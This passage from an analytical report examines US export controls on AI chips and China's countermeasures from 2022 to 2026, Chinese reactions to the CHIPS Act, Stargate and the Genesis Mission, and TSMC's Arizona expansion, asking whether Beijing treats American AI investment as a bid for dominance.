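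### Controls and countermeasures, 2022–2026

The American rules of October 7, 2022, restricted advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and supplies for Chinese chip factories and supercomputers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). A year later the Commerce Department tightened the limits on chips. It also restricted more types of chipmaking equipment and extended the equipment rules to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The rules of December 2, 2024, added 140 entities to the Entity List, with the stated goal of impairing China's ability to produce advanced chips for AI, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

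| American measure | Chinese response | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022: controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools | A World Trade Organization complaint in December 2022, and export licences for gallium and germanium from August 1, 2023 | Beijing later added a ban on exports of both metals to the United States |
| October 17, 2023: wider controls on chips and tools | October 20, 2023: licences for some graphite exports | Beijing later added stricter checks on graphite for American buyers |
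| December 2, 2024: new chip rules and 140 Entity List additions | December 3, 2024: ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and on supplying dual-use items to its military | General ban suspended until January 27, 2027; military ban in force |
| April 2, 2025: broad tariffs | April 4, 2025: licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| September 29, 2025: Entity List extended to companies at least half owned by listed ones | October 9, 2025: much wider rare-earth controls | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
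| November 19, 2026: rule on remote access to chips | A threat of countermeasures | No retaliation |

China's 2025 rare-earth controls had the greatest effect of all its measures. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply of rare earths, a group of 17 metals. The April controls covered dysprosium and terbium, which are used in powerful magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In May, Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week because it was short of magnets.

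Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that Beijing went further in October, adding five rare earths to its controls and, for the first time, covering products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Washington had long applied its chip controls to foreign-made products in the same way. The October rules also provided for case-by-case review of exports meant for making the most advanced chips or for developing AI with potential military uses. This gave Beijing a way to slow American AI as well as American car production.

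Beijing hardly used the October rules. It suspended them for a year after Xi and Trump met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry extended the suspension by two months on November 9, 2026, a day before it was due to expire. On November 24 the ministry did the same for the suspension of the December 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

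### What the countermeasures were for

The table below sets out what one would expect to see if each explanation were the main one.

| Chinese measure | Fear of domination | Bargaining for relief | Industrial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mineral and rare-earth controls | Beijing denies materials to American chipmakers and weapons makers for as long as the danger lasts. | They closely follow an American act, and Beijing lifts them for a price. | Beijing keeps materials and processing methods at home whatever Washington does. |
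| Antitrust cases and blacklisting of foreign companies | They hit companies that strengthen American AI or armed forces. | They begin before talks and end with a deal. | They hit companies whose customers Chinese rivals could take. |
| State investment in chips | It rises sharply when Washington tightens controls, even at the price of waste. | It plays little part, because factories take years to build. | It grows from a date before the controls. |
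| Pressure not to buy Nvidia chips | It covers any American chip that Washington could cut off or disable. | It eases when Washington offers something better. | It is strongest where Chinese substitutes exist. |

The timing of the mineral controls suggests that Beijing uses them to bargain. It announced its gallium ban one day after Washington issued new export rules in December 2024. It published the October 2025 controls ten days after Washington extended the Entity List to companies owned by those already on it, and three weeks before Xi and Trump met. In return for Beijing suspending its controls, Washington suspended that extension and halved a tariff it had imposed over fentanyl.

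The main chip controls stayed in place. If Chinese leaders had thought those controls were part of an imminent bid for dominance, they would probably have asked for more before giving up their strongest leverage, even temporarily. But they may have judged that Washington would never lift the controls. They may also have expected some relief later, since Trump said after the summit that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a much better chip than any the company could then sell in China.

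Beijing kept the controls most clearly tied to military use. The April 2025 licensing requirements are still in force, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the ban on dual-use exports to American military users never lapsed. This is consistent with fear of American power, but states commonly withhold military supplies from rivals, and Washington has restricted arms sales to China since 1989. Keeping the licensing requirements also gives Beijing something to offer in the next negotiation.

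Industrial policy explains some of what the October rules covered, but protecting Chinese industry was probably not their main purpose. The rules applied to processing equipment and technology, and to materials for lithium batteries. China leads in these industries and has reason to keep its methods at home. Yet Beijing suspended the rules within weeks, which it would have had little reason to do if it had mainly wanted to protect those industries.

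China's investigations of American chip companies look like bargaining. Its market regulator opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia on December 9, 2024, a week after the United States issued new chip rules. It announced a preliminary finding against the company in September 2025, while trade negotiators were meeting in Madrid. The case concerned conditions attached to an acquisition in 2020, so the regulator could have acted much earlier. According to the White House, Beijing agreed after the Busan summit to end its investigations of American chip companies.

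In October 2025 China's commerce ministry put TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, on its "unreliable entity" list, which can bar foreign companies from trading with or investing in China. TechInsights had published findings about Huawei's chips. Its reports help Washington judge whether U.S. export controls are working, so the ministry may have wanted to keep information from American officials as well as to create leverage.

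The state chip fund is weaker evidence of how Beijing reads American intentions. In May 2024 Beijing started the fund's third phase with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), roughly as much as the first two phases combined. American controls may have made the third phase larger, but the fund dates from 2014, and Beijing could have expanded it because it feared being cut off or simply because it wanted to build an industry.

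### Matching responses to American measures

Beijing does not respond to every American measure, and it adjusts its responses when it does. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued guidance that exporters still needed licences to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. When asked four days later about American efforts to close chip "loopholes", a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson criticised Washington but announced no new measures, Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls* (2026) reports. Later in June, Beijing put ten American companies on its export control list and restricted 46 from government procurement, according to Seth's *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (2026).

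The package of August 5, 2026 was more elaborate. The US Federal Communications Commission had been restricting Chinese drones, testing laboratories, routers and robots, and on July 31 the Department of Homeland Security blacklisted more than 40 Chinese entities over forced labour in Xinjiang. Beijing answered many of these measures in kind:

- It tightened controls on exports of drones and their parts to the United States.
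- It blacklisted an American testing company that had assisted the communications commission.
- It blacklisted six other American entities over their part in the Xinjiang sanctions.
- It suspended follow-up factory inspections that American certifiers carried out on behalf of Chinese certification bodies.
- It opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers.

ChinaTechNews' *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026) reports that the bank BNP Paribas thought China was starting to copy Washington's methods. China's commerce ministry called the retaliatory package "generally restrained" and threatened more measures if Washington introduced new restrictions, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). The ministry had an interest in saying so, but the package did not revive the suspended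 rare-earth rules, which would have hurt far more.

China's two strongest responses, in April and October 2025, followed tariffs and a blacklist rule rather than new limits on AI chips. This is some evidence that Beijing did not see the chip controls as a uniquely grave danger. The evidence is weaker for the early years, because in 2022 Beijing had few tools ready for retaliation. Its regulations on dual-use exports took effect only on December 1, 2024, two days before the gallium ban, but by late 2026 it had all the tools it needed to retaliate.

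### The refusal of Nvidia chips

Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying chips that Washington was willing to sell. Unlike its other countermeasures, this one mainly deprives Chinese developers rather than Americans.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the American controls. Washington stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and agreed to allow it again in July. On July 31 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" that could track or disable the chips remotely. Nvidia denied that they existed. Chinese officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, and in September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. The suspicion had some basis, because members of Congress had introduced a bill requiring exported chips to report their location, and Hendrycks and colleagues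 had recommended the same feature.

In January 2026 Washington began reviewing licence applications to export the more powerful H200 to China case by case, rather than presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Sellers had to certify that American customers had enough chips, have independent American laboratories test the products, and check who would use them. In April the American commerce secretary said Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to Chinese companies. A Chinese analyst quoted by Global Times blamed uncertainty about American policy and security concerns. In June Beijing had still not approved imports.

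Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to October 25, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and did not explain why. The French technology site Begeek wrote in *Nvidia met fin à ses ventes de puces H200 en Chine* (2026) that Beijing had already been accepting fewer deliveries. It is therefore unclear which government ended the sales, but they show that Beijing never refused the chips completely.

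The obvious explanation is that Beijing fears dependence on American chips more than delays to its AI development. Washington had blocked the H20 and released it again within about three months, so no Chinese company could count on future supplies. In July 2025, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also said publicly that the aim of selling China weaker chips was to get its developers addicted to American technology. Programs written for Nvidia chips need work before they run well on others, so every large purchase would have made a later switch harder.

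A desire to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would lead to the same policy. These companies need customers to fund new factories and need developers to improve their software, and Nvidia would take both away from them. A protected domestic industry would also end China's dependence on American chips, so Chinese officials may not separate the two motives. Beijing may also have been bargaining. It rejected the H20, and within months Washington offered the H200, although Nvidia's lobbying in the United States could explain that offer.

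While Beijing was discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips, Chinese AI companies were renting them on a large scale in foreign data centres. This helps to distinguish between two possible motives for Beijing's policy: avoiding dependence on American chips and protecting Chinese chipmakers. A company can keep using chips it has bought after Washington changes the rules, but new rules can cut off its access to rented ones. If dependence were the main worry, we would expect Beijing to have discouraged renting at least as strongly as buying. Tolerating renting fits protection better, because it reserved data centres inside China for Chinese chips while the leading laboratories used American ones abroad. One reply is that chips in Malaysia pose less of a spying or sabotage risk to China than chips in Chinese government and industrial systems.

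Beijing's refusal of H20s and H200s also suggests that its leaders thought they had years to catch up with American AI. If they had expected the United States to gain a sudden and permanent lead, they would have wanted every available chip at once and worried about dependence later. But the option to rent American chips weakens this inference, because it let Beijing protect its chipmakers without cutting its best laboratories off from American hardware.

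### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The new American rule puts that arrangement at risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) became public on November 16 and took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately but the government may revise it after public comment. Earlier rules mainly controlled where chips went and who received them, while this one also controls whom a foreign data centre serves.

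An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, while the largest American data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several of them.

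Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or they may lose access to American chips. The bureau will judge applications case by case. It exempts the commercial systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes for diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they report their shipments. The bureau warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls. The rule makes it harder, too, for designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad.

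Chinese officials could find support in the text for either reading of American aims. The exemption for recommendation systems and the case-by-case review would be odd in a plan to cripple China's whole digital economy. But the bureau says it aims to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, whether or not those companies work for the military. It argues that such models could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation.

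The new rule could slow Chinese laboratories considerably. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the companies, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. American companies' defences against distillation had already helped to delay it, and the new rule could push it into 2027.

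Losses on that scale gave Beijing a reason to retaliate, and it could have done so without announcing any new restriction. The suspension of its gallium ban was due to end on November 27, eight days after the rule took effect, and the ban would have returned if Beijing had done nothing. Instead, Beijing extended the suspension several days early. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines then agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

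Zhou Mi, a researcher at a commerce ministry institute, told the newspaper that China was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted, and that different American agencies had "different practices". The Commerce Department's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), had given that view some support by saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce but retained "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further.

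This restraint is the best evidence of bargaining in the record, because the rule directly targeted China's ability to train advanced models and Beijing had a response ready. Leaders who thought an American bid for dominance was close to success would have been less likely to hold back, though they might still have done so to gain time. The Straits Times mentions other reasons for patience: Xi wants calm before a party congress in 2027, he was due to see Trump again in December, and nobody yet knew how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Waiting also serves Beijing's industrial policy, since Chinese companies that lose rented Nvidia chips will have to buy more from Huawei.

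Since 2022, Beijing has mostly behaved as if it expects to keep dealing with Washington. It has usually restrained its responses, and it has suspended its most damaging controls in exchange for limited relief while keeping those that affect American weapons. Its leaders may still fear American domination in the long run, but little in their countermeasures suggests that they consider it imminent.

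The remote-access rule could provide a better test. If Washington enforces it and again offers H200s for sale, Beijing will have to either allow American chips into China or accept much slower progress at its leading laboratories. Buying the chips would suggest that Beijing refused them earlier because its laboratories could still rent them remotely. Refusing again would be much stronger evidence that Beijing fears dependence on American chips more than it fears delays in AI development.

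## Chinese reactions to the CHIPS Act and American AI data centres

Chip factories and data centres are easier to defend as ordinary industrial policy than export controls, because they add to American capacity without directly reducing China's. Beijing has mostly accepted this distinction. Its officials have objected mainly to the conditions attached to American chip subsidies. Chinese experts have described American data centres as a competitive challenge, a doubtful investment and sometimes an example to follow.

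### What the CHIPS Act pays for and what it forbids

The CHIPS and Science Act provides $52.7 billion. Of this, $39 billion is for building, expanding and equipping American chip factories and $11 billion is for research, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a 2023 report to Congress by Sargent, Sutter and Singh. The rest supports defence needs, training and cooperation with allies. Companies can also claim a 25% tax credit on factory investment, according to CSIS's *A Look at the CHIPS-Related Portions of CHIPS+*. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022) cited an estimate that the credit would be worth $24 billion.

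Washington passed the CHIPS Act partly for domestic reasons. The American share of the world's chipmaking capacity had fallen from about 36% in 1990 to about 10% in 2020, and none of the most advanced capacity was in the United States. The pandemic then interrupted supplies from East Asia. Sargent and colleagues also list China's rise among the motives. The White House announcement, quoted in *The CHIPS and Sciences ACT of 2022* (Pan-Giordano and Zhou, 2022), promised that the law would lower costs, create jobs, strengthen supply chains "and Counter China".

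The money comes with two main conditions. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that wrote the detailed rules, sets them out for applicants in its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

- **Expansion:** For ten years after the award, a recipient may not build a new chip factory in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or enlarge an existing one there by more than 5%. Existing factories that make older "legacy" chips may grow by 10%, and new legacy factories are possible if they mainly serve the local market.
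- **Technology:** A recipient may not knowingly conduct joint research with Chinese companies, or license technology to them, in fields that Washington considers sensitive. Projects that were under way before September 2023 can continue if the recipient's agreement lists them.

A company that breaks the expansion rule can lose its whole award, and one that breaks the technology rule will lose it. For logic chips, which perform calculations, *CHIPS Act* (2022), by the law firm Orrick, puts the line between older and newer technology at 28 nanometres. Companies that take only the tax credit face similar limits on expansion. A chipmaker that takes neither is not bound by these conditions, although export controls still apply.

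### Objections to the subsidy and to the China clauses

China's foreign ministry distinguished the CHIPS Act's subsidies from its restrictions even before the bill became law. On July 28, 2022, spokesperson Zhao Lijian said that it was up to the United States how to develop itself, but that it should not obstruct normal exchanges with China. The day after Biden signed the Act, another spokesperson, Wang Wenbin, likewise said, "How to develop itself is the US's own business" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on August 10, 2022*, 2022). Wang mentioned the "huge subsidies", but complained chiefly about terms that limited companies' investment and trade in China, which he called economic coercion.

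The commerce ministry took the same position a week later. Global Times' *Chinese ministry says US chip law violates international trade rules* (2022) reports that ministry spokesperson Shu Jueting called the subsidies a "typical differentiated industry support policy" and the clauses about China "obviously discriminatory".

Chinese chipmakers had more immediate reasons to object. The Shanghai consultancy ICWise estimated that the Act would cut China's capacity by 180,000 large wafers a month by 2025, according to the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP. The China Semiconductor Industry Association, a state-backed group with 744 member companies, warned that the law would "inevitably lead to chaos" in the industry, as Che reported in *Tech war*. The association's vice chairman, Yu Xiekang, told a conference that the Act was meant to help China's rivals, according to Bloomberg's *China Attacks US Chip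 Handouts While Warning of Market Slowdown* (2022). At the same conference, he advised Chinese companies to do more of their own research while remaining open to foreign partners.

Experts outside the ministries were more willing to describe the law as part of a plan. The economist Gao Lingyun said it aimed to contain China's development and give American technology an edge. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called it "semiconductor hegemony" and its China clauses "poisonous". Zhu Jing (2022), in *《2022芯片与科学法》对我国集成电路产业的影响和建议*, considered the Act alongside a proposed chip alliance with Japan and South Korea, and concluded that Washington was trying to isolate China's industry from the global supply chain. Zhu works for Beijing's semiconductor industry association, so the article reflects the view of a well-informed part of the industry rather than the government's position.

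Other Chinese commentators thought the clauses would hurt American companies. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Beijing technology association, pointed out that Intel earned 20–30% of its revenue in China and was unlikely to leave. Sun and Wang (2022), in *U.S. CHIPS Act Serves No One*, traced the law to an earlier Senate bill that had stalled for a year while Democrats and Republicans quarrelled and Congress kept trying to add anti-China provisions. They still thought Washington wanted to maintain its technological supremacy.

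In January 2025 China's commerce ministry said it would investigate complaints that subsidised American companies were selling older types of chips in China at unfairly low prices, CGTN (2025) reported. These chips go into home appliances and communications systems, not advanced AI. Malay Mail (2025) noted that the accusation echoed the Biden administration's own reasons for raising tariffs on Chinese chips. The ministry was treating the American subsidies as an ordinary trade problem.

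The ministry used much stronger language in September 2025, when it opened an investigation into American discrimination against China's chip industry. According to Xinhua's *China launches anti-discrimination probe into relevant US measures on integrated circuits* (2025), the ministry accused Washington of "containment and suppression" of Chinese advanced chips and AI. The investigation covered tariffs, export controls, American guidance against using Huawei's AI chips, and Washington's use of the CHIPS Act to restrict business with China. It did not cover the act's subsidies.

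Beijing has therefore complained about the subsidy's effect on prices and market share, and has accused the United States of containment only over the restrictions. This suggests that Chinese officials distinguish American industrial policy from measures aimed at China. But trade law may also have shaped their wording. A government challenging a foreign law under World Trade Organization rules or China's own Foreign Trade Law has to show discrimination, so officials who feared the factories for military reasons would gain little by saying so in a trade complaint.

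### Stargate, the Genesis Mission and company spending

Stargate is much larger than the CHIPS Act, but the investment is private, as Nover noted in *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley*. OpenAI and its partners plan to spend up to $500 billion over four years on data centres and their power supply. Ni reported in the Chinese edition of Global Times (*松绑人工智能监管,面临多个现实挑战,特朗普公布5000亿美元AI投资计划*) that the partners would commit $100 billion immediately and had already started work on ten buildings in Texas. Trump announced the project at the White House and said the aim was to keep the technology in the United States, which made Stargate look like government policy.

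The Genesis Mission, a government programme, has less money behind it than its publicity suggests. It aims to double American scientific productivity in ten years, according to CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*. Trump's order tells the Energy Department to combine federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI models on one platform and to choose at least 20 scientific challenges for it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, point out that the order cannot provide new funds or legal powers, so the full plan depends on Congress. The programme's first public challenges include work on nuclear weapons, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, although the Energy Department presented it in November 2025 as a way to transform science and innovation.

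The largest technology companies spend far more than either programme. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, and by October their plans had grown to as much as $740 billion, based on the sum of the figures in Fortune. Some of that money pays for warehouses and other ordinary equipment, but most of the growth comes from AI. Chan told Congress that American data centres were reaching gigawatt scale, meaning one site can draw as much electricity as a large power station produces.

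### Manhattan Project, bubble or model

The comparison between American AI programmes and the Manhattan Project came from Washington, so a Chinese writer who repeats it may not be expressing alarm. Trump's order describes the Genesis Mission as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which an opinion article in the South China Morning Post called compelling but misleading.

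Chinese experts disagree about the comparison. Xin and colleagues at Fudan accept it, and are impressed by how the Genesis Mission would turn scattered federal data into what they call a "strategic force". Li Yan rejects it, and thinks the label is little more than a political rallying point. Li still believes that the programme is aimed at China, although the order names no country. Li thinks Washington has realised that chip embargoes and private spending are not enough to stay ahead, and that the government must pay for basic research that companies avoid. Li also concedes that combining AI with scientific research makes sense, which is how one might describe a rival's sound industrial policy.

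Stargate received a similar response. Some months after the launch, Li Zheng wrote in the Chinese Global Times that some people called it the Manhattan Project of the AI era, but that unlike the atomic bomb, it needs paying customers, including foreign ones. Li argued that American tariffs had raised the cost of building data centres by 5–15% and made other countries more likely to retaliate against American technology companies. In the same newspaper, Zhu Shuai called Stargate a $500 billion gamble. Zhu thought it could intensify global competition and even bring a technology blockade, but added that public interest in it cooled when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its new model soon after the launch.

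Di expects the American AI boom to end like the internet bubble, partly because of how the companies finance one another. Nvidia, which he compares to a seller of shovels in a gold rush, is tied to its main customers by debt, share valuations and orders. He advises investors to sell AI holdings near the peak and keep gold, silver and Chinese currency until prices fall. He would hardly give this advice if he thought the data centres were about to give Washington control over China. However, the buildings and chips would remain after a financial crash, and a government or a surviving company could buy them cheaply.

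The energy argument rests on physical limits, not share prices. Chan cites an International Energy Agency forecast that American data centres will use 426 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly 9% of the country's demand and more than twice as much as in 2024. China has added as much generating capacity in four years as the entire American grid has. Li Yan sees a paradox in the Genesis Mission, which is supposed to help solve energy problems but will use a great deal of power. Power shortages can delay construction, but they give Beijing little reason to relax because American companies have strong incentives to overcome them.

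In *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示* ("Challenges and Lessons of the US Stargate Project for China's AI Development"), Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang (2025) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research institution, express more worry than the newspaper articles do. Their work was supported by a broader science ministry project on national science and technology planning. They write that Stargate is meant to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence and so consolidate American technological hegemony. They expect a tighter technology blockade and fiercer competition for markets and talent. Yet they recommend spending more on research, connecting companies with universities, attracting scientists from abroad and expanding international cooperation. Apart from the emphasis on overcoming technological bottlenecks, the same advice might be given to any government that had fallen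 behind in an industry.

### China's own programmes

China has a counterpart to most of these measures, and in chips its public spending is larger.

| American programme | Chinese counterpart |
|---|---|
| CHIPS Act: $52.7 billion in public money, plus tax credits | About $150 billion in state spending on chips by early 2023, and a third phase of the state chip fund since 2024 |
| Stargate: up to $500 billion over four years, privately funded | An AI industry plan of one trillion yuan (about $138 billion), reported in January 2025 |
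| Genesis Mission: AI research using federal data and supercomputers | An AI system for scientific research on the national supercomputing network, launched in December 2025 |
| Company spending: up to $740 billion planned by four companies for 2026 | More than $53 billion planned by Alibaba over three years |

TechPowerUp's *The Empire Strikes Back* (2025) presented the trillion-yuan plan as an answer to Stargate. The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026) described the supercomputing project as a rival to the Genesis Mission because it appeared a month later. But a system connected to a national network takes longer than a month to build, so China had probably started before Trump announced the mission. According to The Star, the system can conduct advanced research without human oversight.

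China's AI Plus initiative, which has no close American equivalent, aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education, scientific research and government services. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers care more about this than about building artificial general intelligence. Chan also describes China's drive for its own chips as "Manhattan Project-like". Analysts apply the Manhattan Project label to both countries, and to projects as different as chip factories and scientific databases, so it is a poor test of whether a programme is a bid for dominance.

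Beijing would contradict itself if it called chip subsidies or a scientific computing network hostile in principle, because it has similar programmes. This may be one reason its officials say that America's development is America's own business. But a government can reasonably fear programmes like its own when a rival runs them, especially if the rival starts from a much stronger position in computing. Alibaba, which is only one Chinese company, plans to spend an average of about $18 billion a year, a small fraction of what any of the four American companies intends to spend.

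### How much these measures show about American aims

The subsidies and tax credits are weak evidence of American aims, because a country that had lost most of its chipmaking would probably pay to recover some of it whatever its aims were. The Genesis Mission is only slightly stronger evidence. Its work on nuclear weapons is military, but the United States has long used its best computers for that purpose, and the executive order that created the programme gives it no money of its own.

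The China clauses reveal more about Washington's aims because they go beyond protecting American taxpayers. The law separately forbids giving CHIPS money to Chinese companies, but Congress also limited what recipients may build in China with their own money and whom they may work with. These limits are good evidence that Washington wanted to slow the Chinese chip industry. They are weaker evidence that it wanted to leave China unable to defend itself, because they bind only companies that accept American support and leave room for older chips. Sargent and colleagues note that American weapons use older chips widely, and Chinese weapons presumably do too.

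The hope of profit explains much of the American spending on computing power, so the scale of that spending reveals little about official intentions. But the resulting capacity does change what the United States could attempt. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that only a state with AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories could be the first to build superintelligence. Very large computing capacity is the main material input to a bid for dominance, and a government that decided to make such a bid could commandeer data centres built for chatbots and online advertising.

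Katzke and Futerman's work partly weakens this argument. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, so a ban on it could be verified. They also think the United States can pursue a general technological lead without joining a race to build superintelligence. If they are right, Beijing need not treat every data centre as a threat and can watch for a separate superintelligence project.

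American AI companies sell services to the public and train the most advanced models, often with the same types of chips, and their data centres can switch between these uses. An outside observer can see a building's size and electricity supply, but not what its computers are doing. Beijing might therefore have much less warning of a change in use than of the construction of a desert compound.

Uncertainty of this kind could be dangerous even if neither government planned to dominate the other. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that as companies approach artificial general intelligence, a government that believes it is behind might consider attacking the data centres that train its rival's best models. Beijing might also act against Taiwan, the essay says, because TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips there. But it suggests that Chinese officials know the American idea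 that the first country to build such AI would gain a decisive advantage, and have probably not thought through all its implications. The Chinese commentary on Stargate and the Genesis Mission is consistent with this, since it discusses blockades, costs and lost markets at length but treats the data centres as something to compete with rather than disable.

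## Mainland Chinese accounts of TSMC's factories in Arizona

TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most powerful AI chips, is expanding in Phoenix, Arizona. Chinese officials treat its factories there differently from other American chip factories because the company is Taiwanese. Beijing claims Taiwan as Chinese territory, and its spokespeople accuse Washington of stripping the island of its most valuable industry. The accusation is one of exploitation, and a government could exploit Taiwan for jobs and tax revenue without seeking dominance in AI.

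### What TSMC plans to build

TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown more than twentyfold since 2020, according to TSMC and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

| Date | Total planned | Plan at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $12 billion | One factory |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Two factories |
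| By April 2024 | $65 billion | Three factories |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Twelve factories and packaging plants |

Much of this money has only been promised so far. By July 2026 Taiwan's government had approved $44 billion for TSMC to invest in its American subsidiary, according to Global Times' *Taiwan island's DPP authorities assists US in seizing the island's competitive industries* (2026).

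TSMC's total investment came into dispute on December 4, 2026, when the company broke ground on its fifth Arizona factory. Trump put the figure at $365 billion, and *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reported that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had announced another $100 billion. TSMC then told Reuters that the total was still $265 billion, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). But the White House repeated the higher number the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026).

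Only the first factory is making chips. It has used N4, a 4-nanometre-class process, since late 2024, and the City of Phoenix says its yield, the share of chips that are usable, is on a par with yields in Taiwan. TSMC (2022) first promised 3-nanometre chips from the second factory in 2026. The date later slipped to 2028, but Wei moved the planned start of volume production up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted the chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). TSMC expects the third factory to make 2-nanometre and more advanced chips by the end of the decade, and has given no date for the fifth.

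### The trade arrangement of 2026

In January 2026 Taiwan agreed to invest heavily in American industry in return for lower tariffs. Thompson Hine (2026), an American law firm, MeriTalk and Supply Chain Dive report these main terms:

- Taiwanese technology companies will invest at least $250 billion in the United States.
- Taiwan will provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment.
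- The United States will charge most Taiwanese goods no more than 15%, down from 20%.
- A Taiwanese company building an American chip factory may import chips equal to 2.5 times its planned capacity free of any special chip tariff. Once the factory is complete, the allowance falls to 1.5 times the new capacity.

The last of these terms concerned a chip tariff that Washington had not yet imposed. In June Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said that Taipei wanted to settle its quotas first and that until then, "the later the better" for the tariff (CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026)). The general rate changed again on July 24, when Washington introduced new tariffs on 60 economies and set Taiwan's at 10%, according to フォーカス台湾's *米国が新関税発動 台湾には10％適用 MFN税率には上乗せなし＝行政院副院長* (2026).

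### The charge of extraction

In December 2022 a Global Times editorial called TSMC's Arizona project "a dark turn" for the chip industry and accused Washington of tricking the company. The Chinese government had kept silent about the plant while repeatedly protesting against American chip restrictions, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese newspaper vents anger at TSMC over new Arizona fab*.

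By December 2024 the Taiwan Affairs Office, the State Council body responsible for policy towards the island, was commenting on the factories. Its spokesperson, Zhu Fenglian, accused Taiwan's governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) of selling out the island (Xin, 2024, *Mainland spokesperson warns of harm to Taiwan's industries*). The office has often returned to the subject since, and together with mainland newspapers it has built an argument in three steps.

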